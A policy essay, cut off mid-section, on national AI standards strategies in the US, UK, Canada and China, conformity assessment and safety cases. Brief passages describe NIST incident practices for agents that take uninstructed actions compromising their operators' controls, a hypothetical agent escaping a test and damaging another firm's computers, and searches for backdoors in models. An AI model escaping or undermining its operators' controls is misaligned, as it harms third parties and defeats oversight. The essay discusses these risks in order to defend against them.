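# National AI standards strategies and what they contribute to safety assurance

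## Technical standards and safety assurance: what each term means

A national AI standards strategy is a government's plan for which technical standards AI needs, which organisations should write them, by when and for what purpose. A technical standard is a published document that sets definitions, requirements, processes or test methods for repeated use. Standards already apply to electric plugs, aircraft software and food hygiene, and governments expect them to serve a similar purpose for AI. Some governments also require developers to register AI models or services, and officials then use standards to decide what a developer has to show.

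Safety is one of the reasons governments give for this activity. The UK government writes in *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), its strategy for digital standards, that standards ensure everyday technologies are "safe, secure and resilient". This conflates conformity with safety, but a product can conform to a standard and still be unsafe. It conforms when it meets the requirements in the document, and it is safe when it is unlikely enough to hurt anyone in the way people actually use it.

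### What a technical standard is

A standard is usually defined as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats it in its entry *standard* (2013). It excludes a firm's internal rulebook, which lacks both consensus and a recognised body's approval, and a specification for a single purchase, which is not for repeated use.

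Standards differ in what they fix. Five kinds matter for AI:

- Terminology standards deal with terms and, as Electropedia's *terminology standard* (2013) has it, usually supply definitions for them. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for AI, with entries for terms such as "machine learning".
- Interface standards set requirements for compatibility at the points where products or systems connect, in the wording of Electropedia's *interface standard* (2013). The Model Context Protocol does this job for AI: it fixes the format in which a language model and an outside tool exchange requests. It began in 2024 as an open specification from one company, Anthropic, so it met the description before any recognised body had approved it.
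- Management-system standards set out how an organisation runs its processes: who is responsible, what staff must write down, how often managers review it. ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI example.
- Test-method standards fix how to measure a property. They sometimes also cover sampling, statistics and the order of tests, as Electropedia's *testing standard* (2013) notes. ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning models that sort items into classes.
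- Performance standards set a result that the product must achieve. A standard that capped the share of tumours an AI scan reader may miss would be one. Accuracy and robustness are both on the list of subjects for which the European Commission has requested AI standards.

A performance standard leaves the maker free to choose the design. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it. A design standard might instead require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which would rule out a steel pipe even if it withstood the pressure. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention. That preference is harder to follow for AI, because a performance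 standard needs a measurable property and a number that people will agree on.

Laws, regulators' guidelines and company safety policies serve similar purposes to standards and are easy to mistake for them. Laws are binding. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, world trade rules use "technical regulation" only for mandatory measures and "standard" only for voluntary ones. A regulator issues guidelines alone, and they are usually not binding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, describes its guidance as its current thinking on a topic, which readers should treat as recommendations. A company safety policy is a commitment that the company writes, interprets and can rewrite. Examples include the frameworks in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

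A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, scores a model by how many real software bugs it fixes. A benchmark doesn't set a minimum acceptable score. A standards body could adopt a benchmark as a test method, and if it added a pass mark, it would have a performance standard.

The bodies that write standards fall into four groups. Most of these appear in the UK government's own list:

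- International: ISO and IEC, whose members are national bodies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which governments do most of the steering.
- Regional: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe.
- National: the British Standards Institution (BSI), which also represents the UK in ISO and IEC, or China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260.
- Industry and professional: the IEEE Standards Association for electrical and electronic engineering, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and ASTM International, a private body based in the United States that covers consumer goods among much else.

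### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Most standards start out voluntary, and the UK government counts this as a strength because experts can revise a voluntary document faster than a parliament can amend a law. But a standard is no longer voluntary in practice once someone who controls something the developer needs makes conformity a condition of getting it.

Legislators have the most leverage because they can have voluntary standards made compulsory. ASTM International first published its voluntary stability standard for dressers, ASTM F2057, in 2000. In December 2022, a US statute called STURDY required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to adopt a voluntary standard as a compulsory one if a recent version met a list of criteria. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) made the newest version of F2057 compulsory from September 2023. Anyone who sells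 a dresser in the United States must now follow a standard that a private committee wrote. According to CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* guidance, this includes supplying an anti-tip device in the package.

The law can also encourage the use of a standard without requiring it. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts conformity with DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software, as one way to meet its software rules. Under the European Union's presumption of conformity, a product that meets certain standards is treated as complying with the law unless the authorities prove otherwise. In both systems a developer may take another approach, but it must then persuade officials that this approach meets the legal requirements.

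Buyers can do much the same without any new law. US federal policy directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards rather than government-written ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Once an agency puts a standard into a tender, suppliers must meet it to win the contract. Private contracts work the same way, and so does insurance if an insurer refuses cover or charges more without a certificate. Standards appeal to agencies, private buyers and insurers because they cannot inspect the developer's work themselves. *Arguing Conformance* (Graydon, Habli and colleagues, 2012) describes conformity as the usual means of passing confidence from software developers to those who must rely on their software.

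### The chain of conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Those requirements must be precise enough to check. For example, the 2019 version of the dresser standard, which CPSC reviewed in *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022), requires an empty dresser with one drawer open to stay upright while a tester loads that drawer with about 50 pounds.

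Carnahan and Phelps distinguish three ways to gather evidence. A test measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure. An inspection examines a design, product or installation, often with considerable professional judgement, and its findings generally apply only to the items inspected or the batch they came from. An audit checks records to see whether an organisation did what it was supposed to do. Each produces a report, but none is a declaration that the product conforms.

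If the maker issues that declaration itself, it is a supplier's declaration of conformity, or self-declaration. Carnahan and Phelps regard this as suitable where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. If an independent third party issues the declaration, it is a certification, and the document is a certificate. A product certificate covers the product, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation works, so a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not direct evidence of how any particular model behaves.

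Accreditation is a statement by another body that a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent. It exists because a certificate is only as reliable as the certifier that issued it. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) provides accreditation. Because the chain of attestation has to end somewhere, accreditation bodies themselves declare that they meet the international standard for accreditors. Peer assessment, in which staff from similar bodies evaluate one another, adds a further check.

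The last step is surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks after the declaration. Without it, a certificate is evidence only of how things stood at the time of the original checks. For radio transmitters, the US Federal Communications Commission requires private certification bodies to take samples from suppliers or the marketplace, check them again, and report the results every year.

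### Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence in the claim that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary for the field, is also based on claims supported by argument and evidence. The word "acceptably" is needed because few useful systems are free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

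People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Suppose a laboratory reports that a chatbot refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. That result supports a claim of safety only if someone can show that the 100 requests resemble what real users will try, and that two failures in a hundred are tolerable given what the chatbot could help users do.

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government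 body that tests advanced models, made them a research topic in 2024.

Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI researchers have used safety cases. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model, and their argument is in effect that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Engineers test aircraft engines by firing birds at them, but that test is one step in a certification argument that rests mainly on years of design decisions.

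An older complaint is that safety cases turn into what engineers call "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion already reached. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases for advanced AI on similar grounds, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That seems right as an account of the method, but paper safety is common enough to have a name, so their answer is less reassuring about how safety cases are used in practice.

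### Conformity and safety: the case of the dresser

Claiming that a system conforms to a standard is different from claiming that it is acceptably safe, and the difference is easiest to see in a product without software.

The 2019 dresser standard had two stability tests, both on a hard, level floor with empty drawers. In the first, the tester opened every drawer and added no weight. In the second, the tester opened one drawer at a time and loaded it with about 50 pounds to represent a five-year-old. A dresser that stayed upright in both tests met the stability requirements.

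Children encounter dressers in different conditions. CPSC gathered reports of 95 child deaths between 2000 and April 2022 involving the fall of a dresser or similar unit without a television. Drawers were partly or completely filled in 53 of the 56 units whose contents were reported, and 47 of the 58 units whose flooring was reported stood on carpet, which makes a dresser less stable. The child had been climbing in 37 of the 49 cases with a known trigger, and a climbing child exerts more force than a stationary object of the same weight.

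Some of the dressers that fell had met the stability standard. CPSC staff could determine whether a unit met the requirements for only 14 of the 95 units in the fatal cases. Two did, one did when tested with the lightest weight allowed, and 11 did not. In the non-fatal incidents that staff assessed, 50 units met the requirements, 106 did not, and the status of the other 205 was unknown. The Commission concluded that compliance with the standard was not likely to reduce the risk adequately.

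These figures weakly suggest that conforming dressers fell less often, so they do not show that the standard was useless. In both sets more units failed than passed, whereas 91 per cent of the 188 dressers that staff assessed in 2018 passed. The evidence is weak because a dresser lasts about 15 years, and many of those in people's homes were older than the ones in the 2018 sample.

The tests in ASTM's 2023 revision are closer to the conditions in a child's bedroom. The tester now opens drawers loaded with simulated clothing, applies a 10-pound horizontal pull, and puts 60 pounds on an open drawer while a block tilts the unit forward as carpet would. Parents' groups and the furniture trade both asked CPSC to adopt the revision, but the commissioners split three to one. Commissioner Richard Trumka titled his statement on the vote "CPSC Makes Grave Error".

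For conformity to imply acceptable safety, all of the following would have to be true:

- The standard covers every serious hazard in the use at hand. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot: a standard for the cord alone does not establish electrical safety if the heating element is outside its scope.
- The tests reproduce the conditions of real use, or harsher ones.
- The pass mark corresponds to a level of risk that is in fact acceptable.
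- The standard suits the product and its setting. The safety-engineering essay *Pitfall* (2019) lists domain, scope and level of integrity as the things to match. An operating system that is safe enough for cars, to take an example from Graydon and colleagues, needs a fresh justification before it goes into an airliner.
- The assessor was competent, and the product in use is still the one that the assessor examined.
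- There is evidence that products built to the standard turn out to be safe.

Evidence of this last sort is scarce even in mature fields. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper by Graydon and Holloway on standards for safety-critical software, found little that was compelling. Aviation software follows DO-178C and has an excellent safety record, but this might be because careful developers both follow the standard and write safe software. Most requirements in such standards concern things like document reviews and test coverage, which affect safety only indirectly. Software can also meet its specification exactly and still create a danger. For example, a car radio that raises its volume as the car speeds up needs a data link to the engine's control unit, and an attacker might use that link to reach the brakes.

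Graydon and Holloway hold that conformity to a standard can never entail a non-trivial safety claim. Few engineers would expect it to. Conformity can still reduce uncertainty about safety, and a standard may also help by teaching developers good practice, keeping incompetent firms out, or giving certifiers leverage to insist on a safer design.

With AI, it is especially hard to ensure that the product in use is still the one assessed. Engineers developed safety cases for systems with fixed specifications and predictable behaviour, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, but the risks of an AI system change with its interactions, its context and any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Strictly speaking, a developer that fine-tunes a model after the assessment has a new system and needs a new safety argument for it.

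## What a national AI standards strategy is, and how industry-led strategies work

Governments publish their plans for AI standards in different forms. The UK has a document devoted to digital standards, Canada has a few commitments inside a general AI strategy, and the United States has a scattering of agency pages, task lists and executive orders. A full strategy would have six parts:

- Aims: what the government wants from standards, such as exports, compatible products, fewer accidents or influence abroad.
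- A priority list: the technologies or problems that come first.
- Targets and dates: how many standards, or which ones, by when.
- A division of labour: who does the research, who drafts, who votes in bodies such as ISO, and who tests and certifies.
- Money: grants for experts, research budgets, funds for laboratories.
- Legal use: whether a regulator, a court or a purchasing office will rely on the finished standard.

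Most governments set out many aims and priorities in their strategies but few deadlines or funding commitments, which makes it hard to hold them to those aims.

### Three models

In a state-planned strategy, the government decides which standards the country needs and assigns the work. China is the main example. Its 2024 guidelines set a target number of AI standards to finish by 2026. In an industry-led strategy, companies decide which standards to write and provide the engineers to write them, while the government pays for research, convenes meetings, publishes voluntary guidelines and promotes the country's positions abroad. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada fit this description. The European Union follows a third model, in which legislators set general requirements and the European Commission then requests standards that specify the details.

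The three models overlap in practice. Company engineers sit on the drafting committees in all of them. Governments in industry-led countries also write first drafts. For example, ETSI's standard on cyber security for AI, EN 304 223, draws on a code of practice that the UK government had already published. The US Congress, which usually leaves standards to private bodies, had the dresser standard made compulsory.

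The models differ in what happens when no company wants a particular standard. Chinese officials can order it, and the European Commission can request it. In an industry-led system, there may be no standard unless the government produces a substitute.

### The United States: from Safety Institute to CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads federal work on AI standards. It is a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce and has no power to regulate AI companies. Its 2019 plan for federal engagement, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, listed nine areas in which AI needed standards, including safety, and encouraged federal agencies to take part in private standards committees. Its 2024 plan, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, sorted topics by whether the science was mature enough for standards. This matters for safety because a committee cannot standardise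 a measurement that researchers have not yet worked out.

In 2023 the Biden administration added an AI Safety Institute to NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
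- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Assess American and foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems.
- Develop evaluation methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, among others.
- Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

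Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, thought the commitment to standards had survived but the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". Carvao also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop standards from limiting innovators. A month later, Carvao described the change as a pivot away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the opposite view, that the Institute was continuing its core mission under a new name.

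The centre's later work offers some support to each side. It kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. By October 2026 it was also writing guidance on agents that escape their operators' controls, a hazard missing from Lutnick's examples. But in March, NIST (2026) briefed its advisers on the centre's five focus areas, and the first three were adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China. The other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

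The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order covers official documents and communications. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" where Lutnick had "AI". Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one seems to have changed only the vocabulary.

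### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The closest thing the United States has to a current AI standards strategy concerns agents, which are systems that can, with little supervision, carry out tasks such as writing code, managing email or shopping. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (17 February 2026), NIST reasons that agents are useful only if they can reach outside systems and internal data. It expects a fragmented market and slow adoption without reliable agents and common ways to connect them.

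The initiative has three pillars, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) page explains what each involves:

- Industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry committees can draw on. It also works to keep US leadership in the international bodies.
- Community-led protocols. NIST looks for obstacles that stop agents from different makers working together, and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source protocols.
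- Research on security and identity. NIST studies how an agent can prove which agent it is, and develops security evaluations that protocol designers and customers can use.

NIST began by asking for information. In January it had issued a request on agent security, with replies due by 9 March. The request invited developers, deployers and security researchers to send case studies and recommendations on topics such as assessing vulnerabilities and measuring security, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). A concept paper on agent identity and authorisation was open for comment until 2 April. The centre planned listening sessions from April on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors.

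The visible results on agent identity were modest by late 2026. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's blog, that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST produced more on incidents and testing, though it did not present all of this work as part of the initiative. The most substantial document for safety is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The authors define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies,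 controls or security measures. They then set out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- Respond: collect and keep evidence, and shut the activity down.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

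These practices resemble a management-system standard. An organisation could follow all ten and still have an agent that often exceeds its instructions, although the organisation would be more likely to notice and stop the agent. More guidance should follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists an update of the agency's incident-response guidelines among the next tasks.

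Other work is closer to test methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments on a draft until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example in planning a cyberattack. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a programme that grades models on data exclusive to NIST, which should make it harder for developers to train on the answers. NIST has also published a report on the statistics of language-model evaluations and another on monitoring systems after release.

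None of these documents is a technical standard in the strict sense, because government agencies wrote them and no recognised standards body has approved them by consensus. An industry committee could later develop standards from them. Some of the work may affect practice sooner through government purchasing, because the centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

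### California's SB 53: disclosure of how developers use standards

State law gives standards some of the legal role they lack under the federal strategy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those that also earn over 500 million dollars a year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

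The law does not require companies to follow any particular standard. A company can comply by explaining that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for its management processes and its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Once it has published the framework, it must follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary standard thus becomes enforceable against a company that has promised to use it.

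How much safety this clause adds depends on which standards exist. If standards bodies have published nothing on measuring uplift or containing agents, a developer has little to incorporate and can truthfully report that. The legislators also left "national standards" undefined, so it is unclear whether a NIST guideline counts as a national standard or only as evidence of best practice. Either way, the clause gives developers a legal reason to consult NIST's voluntary documents.

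### The United Kingdom's Digital Standards Strategy

The UK government published its strategy on 17 June 2026, to run until 2030. It covers AI, cybersecurity, advanced connectivity, quantum technologies, semiconductors and the internet. Its four objectives are:

- To support innovation and economic value through standards, with steady British participation from research through to assurance and compliance.
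- To keep the international standards system efficient, open, merit-based and expert-led.
- To make sure that international standards reflect British values and interests and meet national security and resilience needs.
- To work with like-minded partners and show international leadership.

Most of the action plan's 16 actions concern people and influence. Officials will pay for placements and training, seek leadership posts in bodies such as the ITU and ETSI, and try to increase the number of British patents that standards depend on. None of the actions commits officials to having a particular AI standard written. The plan has no budget figure and only one recurring deadline, an annual public report on progress.

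The strategy addresses safety mostly through security. The government warns that standards without appropriate safeguards create risks to the country's resilience, and it promises to monitor risks to security and to society's values. Its best example is EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems across their whole life. The government's technology department and the National Cyber Security Centre both contributed to it. The strategy mentions assurance once, in the first objective, as a stage of the standards process in which British experts should take part. It doesn't address how a standard might support a claim that an AI system is safe.

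### Canada: standards, certification and a safety institute

The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is broader, running from school courses to supercomputers, but it has more concrete provisions on safety. Three of them belong together:

- 50 million Canadian dollars to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out transparent evaluations of models.
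- A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme, to help people identify trustworthy AI products.
- Renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme, to support testing and certification based on standards.

Together these could form most of a conformity assessment chain, in which research produces test methods, standards adopt them, and certifiers apply them. The government has announced the certification programme but has not said which standards a product must meet, who will check the product, or whether anyone will check it again after an update. If the certificate covers a company's processes, customers may wrongly take "trusted" to describe how the product behaves.

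Canada also plans shared evaluation standards and benchmarks through the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which it launched with Germany in February 2026. It already has a domestic standard on accessible and equitable AI, from 2025, which the government describes as the world's first. That standard addresses a harm that falls mainly on people with little market power, so an industry-led strategy does not rule out such standards.

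### How much concerns trade and adoption, and how much safety

All three governments treat safety largely as a way to increase AI adoption. The Canadian government is the most open about this, calling safety "the most fundamental form of trust" and arguing that people will not use technologies they consider dangerous. It cites a survey in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI.

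| Text | Trade, growth and adoption | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| US statement of the centre's tasks, 2025 | Dominance of international standards; opposition to burdensome foreign regulation; assessment of competition | Security guidelines; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; the word "safety" only in the institute's old name |
| US announcement of the agent initiative, 2026 | "Adopted" or "adoption" six times | Agent security as a research subject; no use of the word "safety" |
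| UK strategy, 2026, without annexes | "Growth" 11 times | "Safety" twice, "safe" once, "assurance" once |
| Canadian strategy, 2026 | Business adoption of AI to rise from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034; 500 million dollars for a technology growth fund; 700 million for computing power for smaller firms | 50 million dollars for the AI Safety Institute; certification; standards funding |

Word counts are crude evidence because much of what American officials now call security, such as testing whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, was called safety a few years ago. Targets are better evidence, and Canada's are the clearest. The Canadian government has committed to a figure for how many businesses will use AI, but its safety provisions set no figure for how many systems the institute will evaluate or how many incidents the government hopes to prevent.

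Promoting AI adoption can be compatible with safety, since a government that wants hospitals to use AI has good reason to want AI that does not injure patients. But adoption depends on people feeling confident, and they can feel confident in an unsafe system. Safety assurance therefore has to justify their confidence as well as produce it.

### The case for industry leadership

Industry leadership is a deliberate policy in all three countries. The UK government promises to champion it, and a US order of June 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) makes working "collaboratively with the private sector" federal policy on AI innovation and security. NIST likewise describes its wider technology strategy as a partnership with US industry to move technologies from development to adoption. The argument for this policy has four premises:

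1. Companies have the expertise that good standards need.
2. Voluntary standards can keep pace with the technology, and laws cannot.
3. Internationally agreed standards open foreign markets.
4. Companies are more likely to follow standards that they helped to write.

If all four hold, the government should support companies' standards work and leave the choice of standards largely to them.

It is mostly true that industry has the expertise. A handful of companies have seen frontier models fail from the inside, and NIST asked for case studies because outsiders have few. The usual objection is capture, since those who know most about a hazard also pay the most to meet a demanding requirement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells financial institutions that those who engage early may help shape practical standards before these influence procurement and supervision. This is sound advice for a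 client, but groups without lawyers or standards staff will find it harder to follow. The UK government's answer is that "more voices make better standards", and it plans grants and mentoring to bring people in. Yet its action plan mentions civil society only once, in a list of groups with which officials will share information. The need for expertise justifies giving engineers a large part in drafting standards, but it is a weaker reason for letting their employers choose which subjects the standards cover.

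How quickly industry produces a standard depends on what the standard is for. Companies can move quickly on interface standards because each gains when its products connect to everyone else's. The Model Context Protocol, for example, started without a committee. A safety standard burdens each company while the benefit spreads to the public and to competitors, so each has a reason to let others go first. Economists would expect too few safety standards from such a system. The dresser standard is consistent with that, since ASTM adopted its more realistic tests only after Congress had acted. So are the two documents here that focus most on safety, the incident practices and EN 304 223, since government agencies wrote the first and supplied the basis for the second. These few cases don't prove a general rule, but they suggest that the government ends up supplying what industry leaves out.

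Governments are not quick at this either. A critic quoted by PYMNTS complained that NIST had responded to the arrival of AI agents with "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening". This is a serious problem for an industry-led strategy if safety standards depend on a government body that only convenes others.

On trade, the UK government cites a study that attributes about 23 per cent of British economic growth since 2000 to standards, and a World Bank report that finds non-tariff measures, most of them linked to standards, shape nearly 90 per cent of world trade. These figures cover standards in general, whoever chose and wrote them, so they support having international standards more than they support industry leadership. They also don't favour strict standards over lax ones, since exporters benefit from a common requirement either way. The critic in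 PYMNTS thinks the American hope of gaining dominance through standards reverses cause and effect, because standards follow dominance rather than create it.

Some survey evidence supports the premise about uptake. The UK government reports that 81 per cent of surveyed businesses say standards give a sustained boost to productivity, so they have a motive to use them. However, the survey measures what businesses gain, and the people an AI system harms are often neither its maker nor its customers. If an agent escapes from a test and damages an unrelated firm's computers, the developer may lose little. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices do include coordination with affected parties, but they are voluntary and written mainly for the organisations running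 the agents.

Supporters of industry leadership can reply that courts and insurers will shift such costs back to developers, who will then want standards that prevent the harm. That may work where the victim can find out whose agent did the damage. NIST's research on agent identity could help victims do that, although the agency presents it mainly as a way to enable new uses and encourage adoption.

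## State-planned standards: China

In China, ministries publish a plan that sets out which standards the country needs, how many, and by when. Committees of officials, researchers and company engineers then draft them. Because the ministries have the authority to order safety standards, a lack of authority cannot explain any shortage of them.

### The 2024 guidelines

The current plan is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (June 2024). Four bodies issued it: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning; and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which runs the national standards system. SAC was listed first among the issuers of an earlier plan, the *Guidelines for the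 Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). The 2024 plan lists MIIT first, which suits its stated goal of "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry".

The plan divides AI standards into seven areas:

- Basic general-purpose standards, such as terminology, testing and management.
- Basic support: data, chips, sensors, computing centres and software frameworks.
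- Key technologies, including large models, agents and embodied AI (AI that controls a robot or other physical machine).
- Products and services, from robots and vehicles to phones and digital humans.
- The use of AI in manufacturing.
- Applications in other fields, such as health care, finance and education.
- Safety and governance.

The seventh area covers the security of data, algorithms and models, as well as safety testing, labels for AI-generated content, ethics review, fairness and robustness. Neither this area nor the entry on agents mentions AI systems escaping human control.

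The ministries set three targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. These targets make the plan easier to check than the British strategy. But the plan has no budget either, and its only provision on legal use is a promise to guide companies towards compliance.

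### Progress towards the targets

Most of the public figures come from SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standardisation for the European standards bodies. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the planned system had grown to 344 standards by December 2025, of which 136 were national and 208 belonged to particular industries. In July it had been 280. These totals include unfinished standards. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* gives a rough figure of just over 80 standards developed by SAC's AI subcommittee by July 2025, some of which may predate the plan. The government has probably passed 50 new standards by now, though SESEC's figures do not separate new standards from old ones.

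Whether China meets its international target of 20 depends on what counts as taking part. Chinese experts had led six published ISO/IEC documents on AI by the end of 2025 and were leading five more. Two of the six came out in 2021 and 2022, before the target existed. But the target requires only participation, and more than 100 Chinese experts sit on the international AI committee, so 20 is not demanding.

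SESEC gives no figure for the 1,000 companies. The nearest figure is the membership of MIIT's own AI standards committee, which passed 800 organisations in its first year, but joining the committee doesn't mean an organisation applies a standard.

The draft of the plan, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南*, included a fourth target, that at least 60 per cent of certain government research projects should produce standards. The ministries dropped this target from the final text and kept only a general wish for closer links between standards and innovation.

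### GB, GB/T, GB/Z and industry standards

The code on a Chinese standard shows how binding it is:

- GB, short for *guobiao* or "national standard", marks a mandatory standard. Companies may not sell products that fall short of it.
- GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which companies may in principle ignore.
- GB/Z marks a national guidance document. Committees often use this grade for technology that is still changing quickly.
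- Industry standards come from a ministry and apply to its sector. YD/T, for example, marks a recommended standard for communications.

The secretariat of TC260, the cybersecurity committee, also issues practice guides, which rank below all of these. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide on the security of AI applications, describes the guides as technical documents that publicise standards and give practical guidance.

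Mandatory AI standards are rare. One on automated driving reached its final draft in June 2026, and Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) gives 1 July 2027 as the proposed start date. Assessors would check the manufacturer's assurance measures, inspect a safety file for the system and run confirmation tests. This is closer to a safety case than a test score alone, and it is feasible partly because driving is a narrow enough task to specify. Another mandatory standard, on basic security requirements for AI agent applications, is in preparation, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a third-party account's post on Sina.

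Recommended standards can be binding in practice. China Briefing, a publication for foreign investors, reports that regulators often use GB/T standards as the benchmark for compliance with binding laws on cybersecurity, personal data and generative AI. It also predicts that state-owned enterprises will write some of these standards into tenders before any law requires it. One standard that supports binding rules is GB/T 45288, a 2025 series on large models that covers general requirements, evaluation methods and service maturity. GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services, has a more direct role in the filing procedure.

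Guidance documents let a committee try out a requirement before imposing it. SAC's AI subcommittee is writing nine of them on agents, including how agents identify themselves, find one another and call tools. Its experts told the December 2025 meeting that after a pilot phase these might become recommended standards or, where warranted, mandatory ones. Companies could therefore be required to follow some of this guidance within a few years.

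An example of an industry standard is YD/T 7173-2026, on managing the risks of AI systems, which MIIT approved in July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 November. It sorts risks into four levels, and *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) gives examples of the lowest and highest. A small financial loss to an organisation is low risk, while a shutdown of its key business, a leak of critical data or severe damage to its property is severe. These examples concern harm to organisations, so a company might use the scale well and still give too little weight to harm to the public.

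### Three committees and their overlaps

Three committees matter most:

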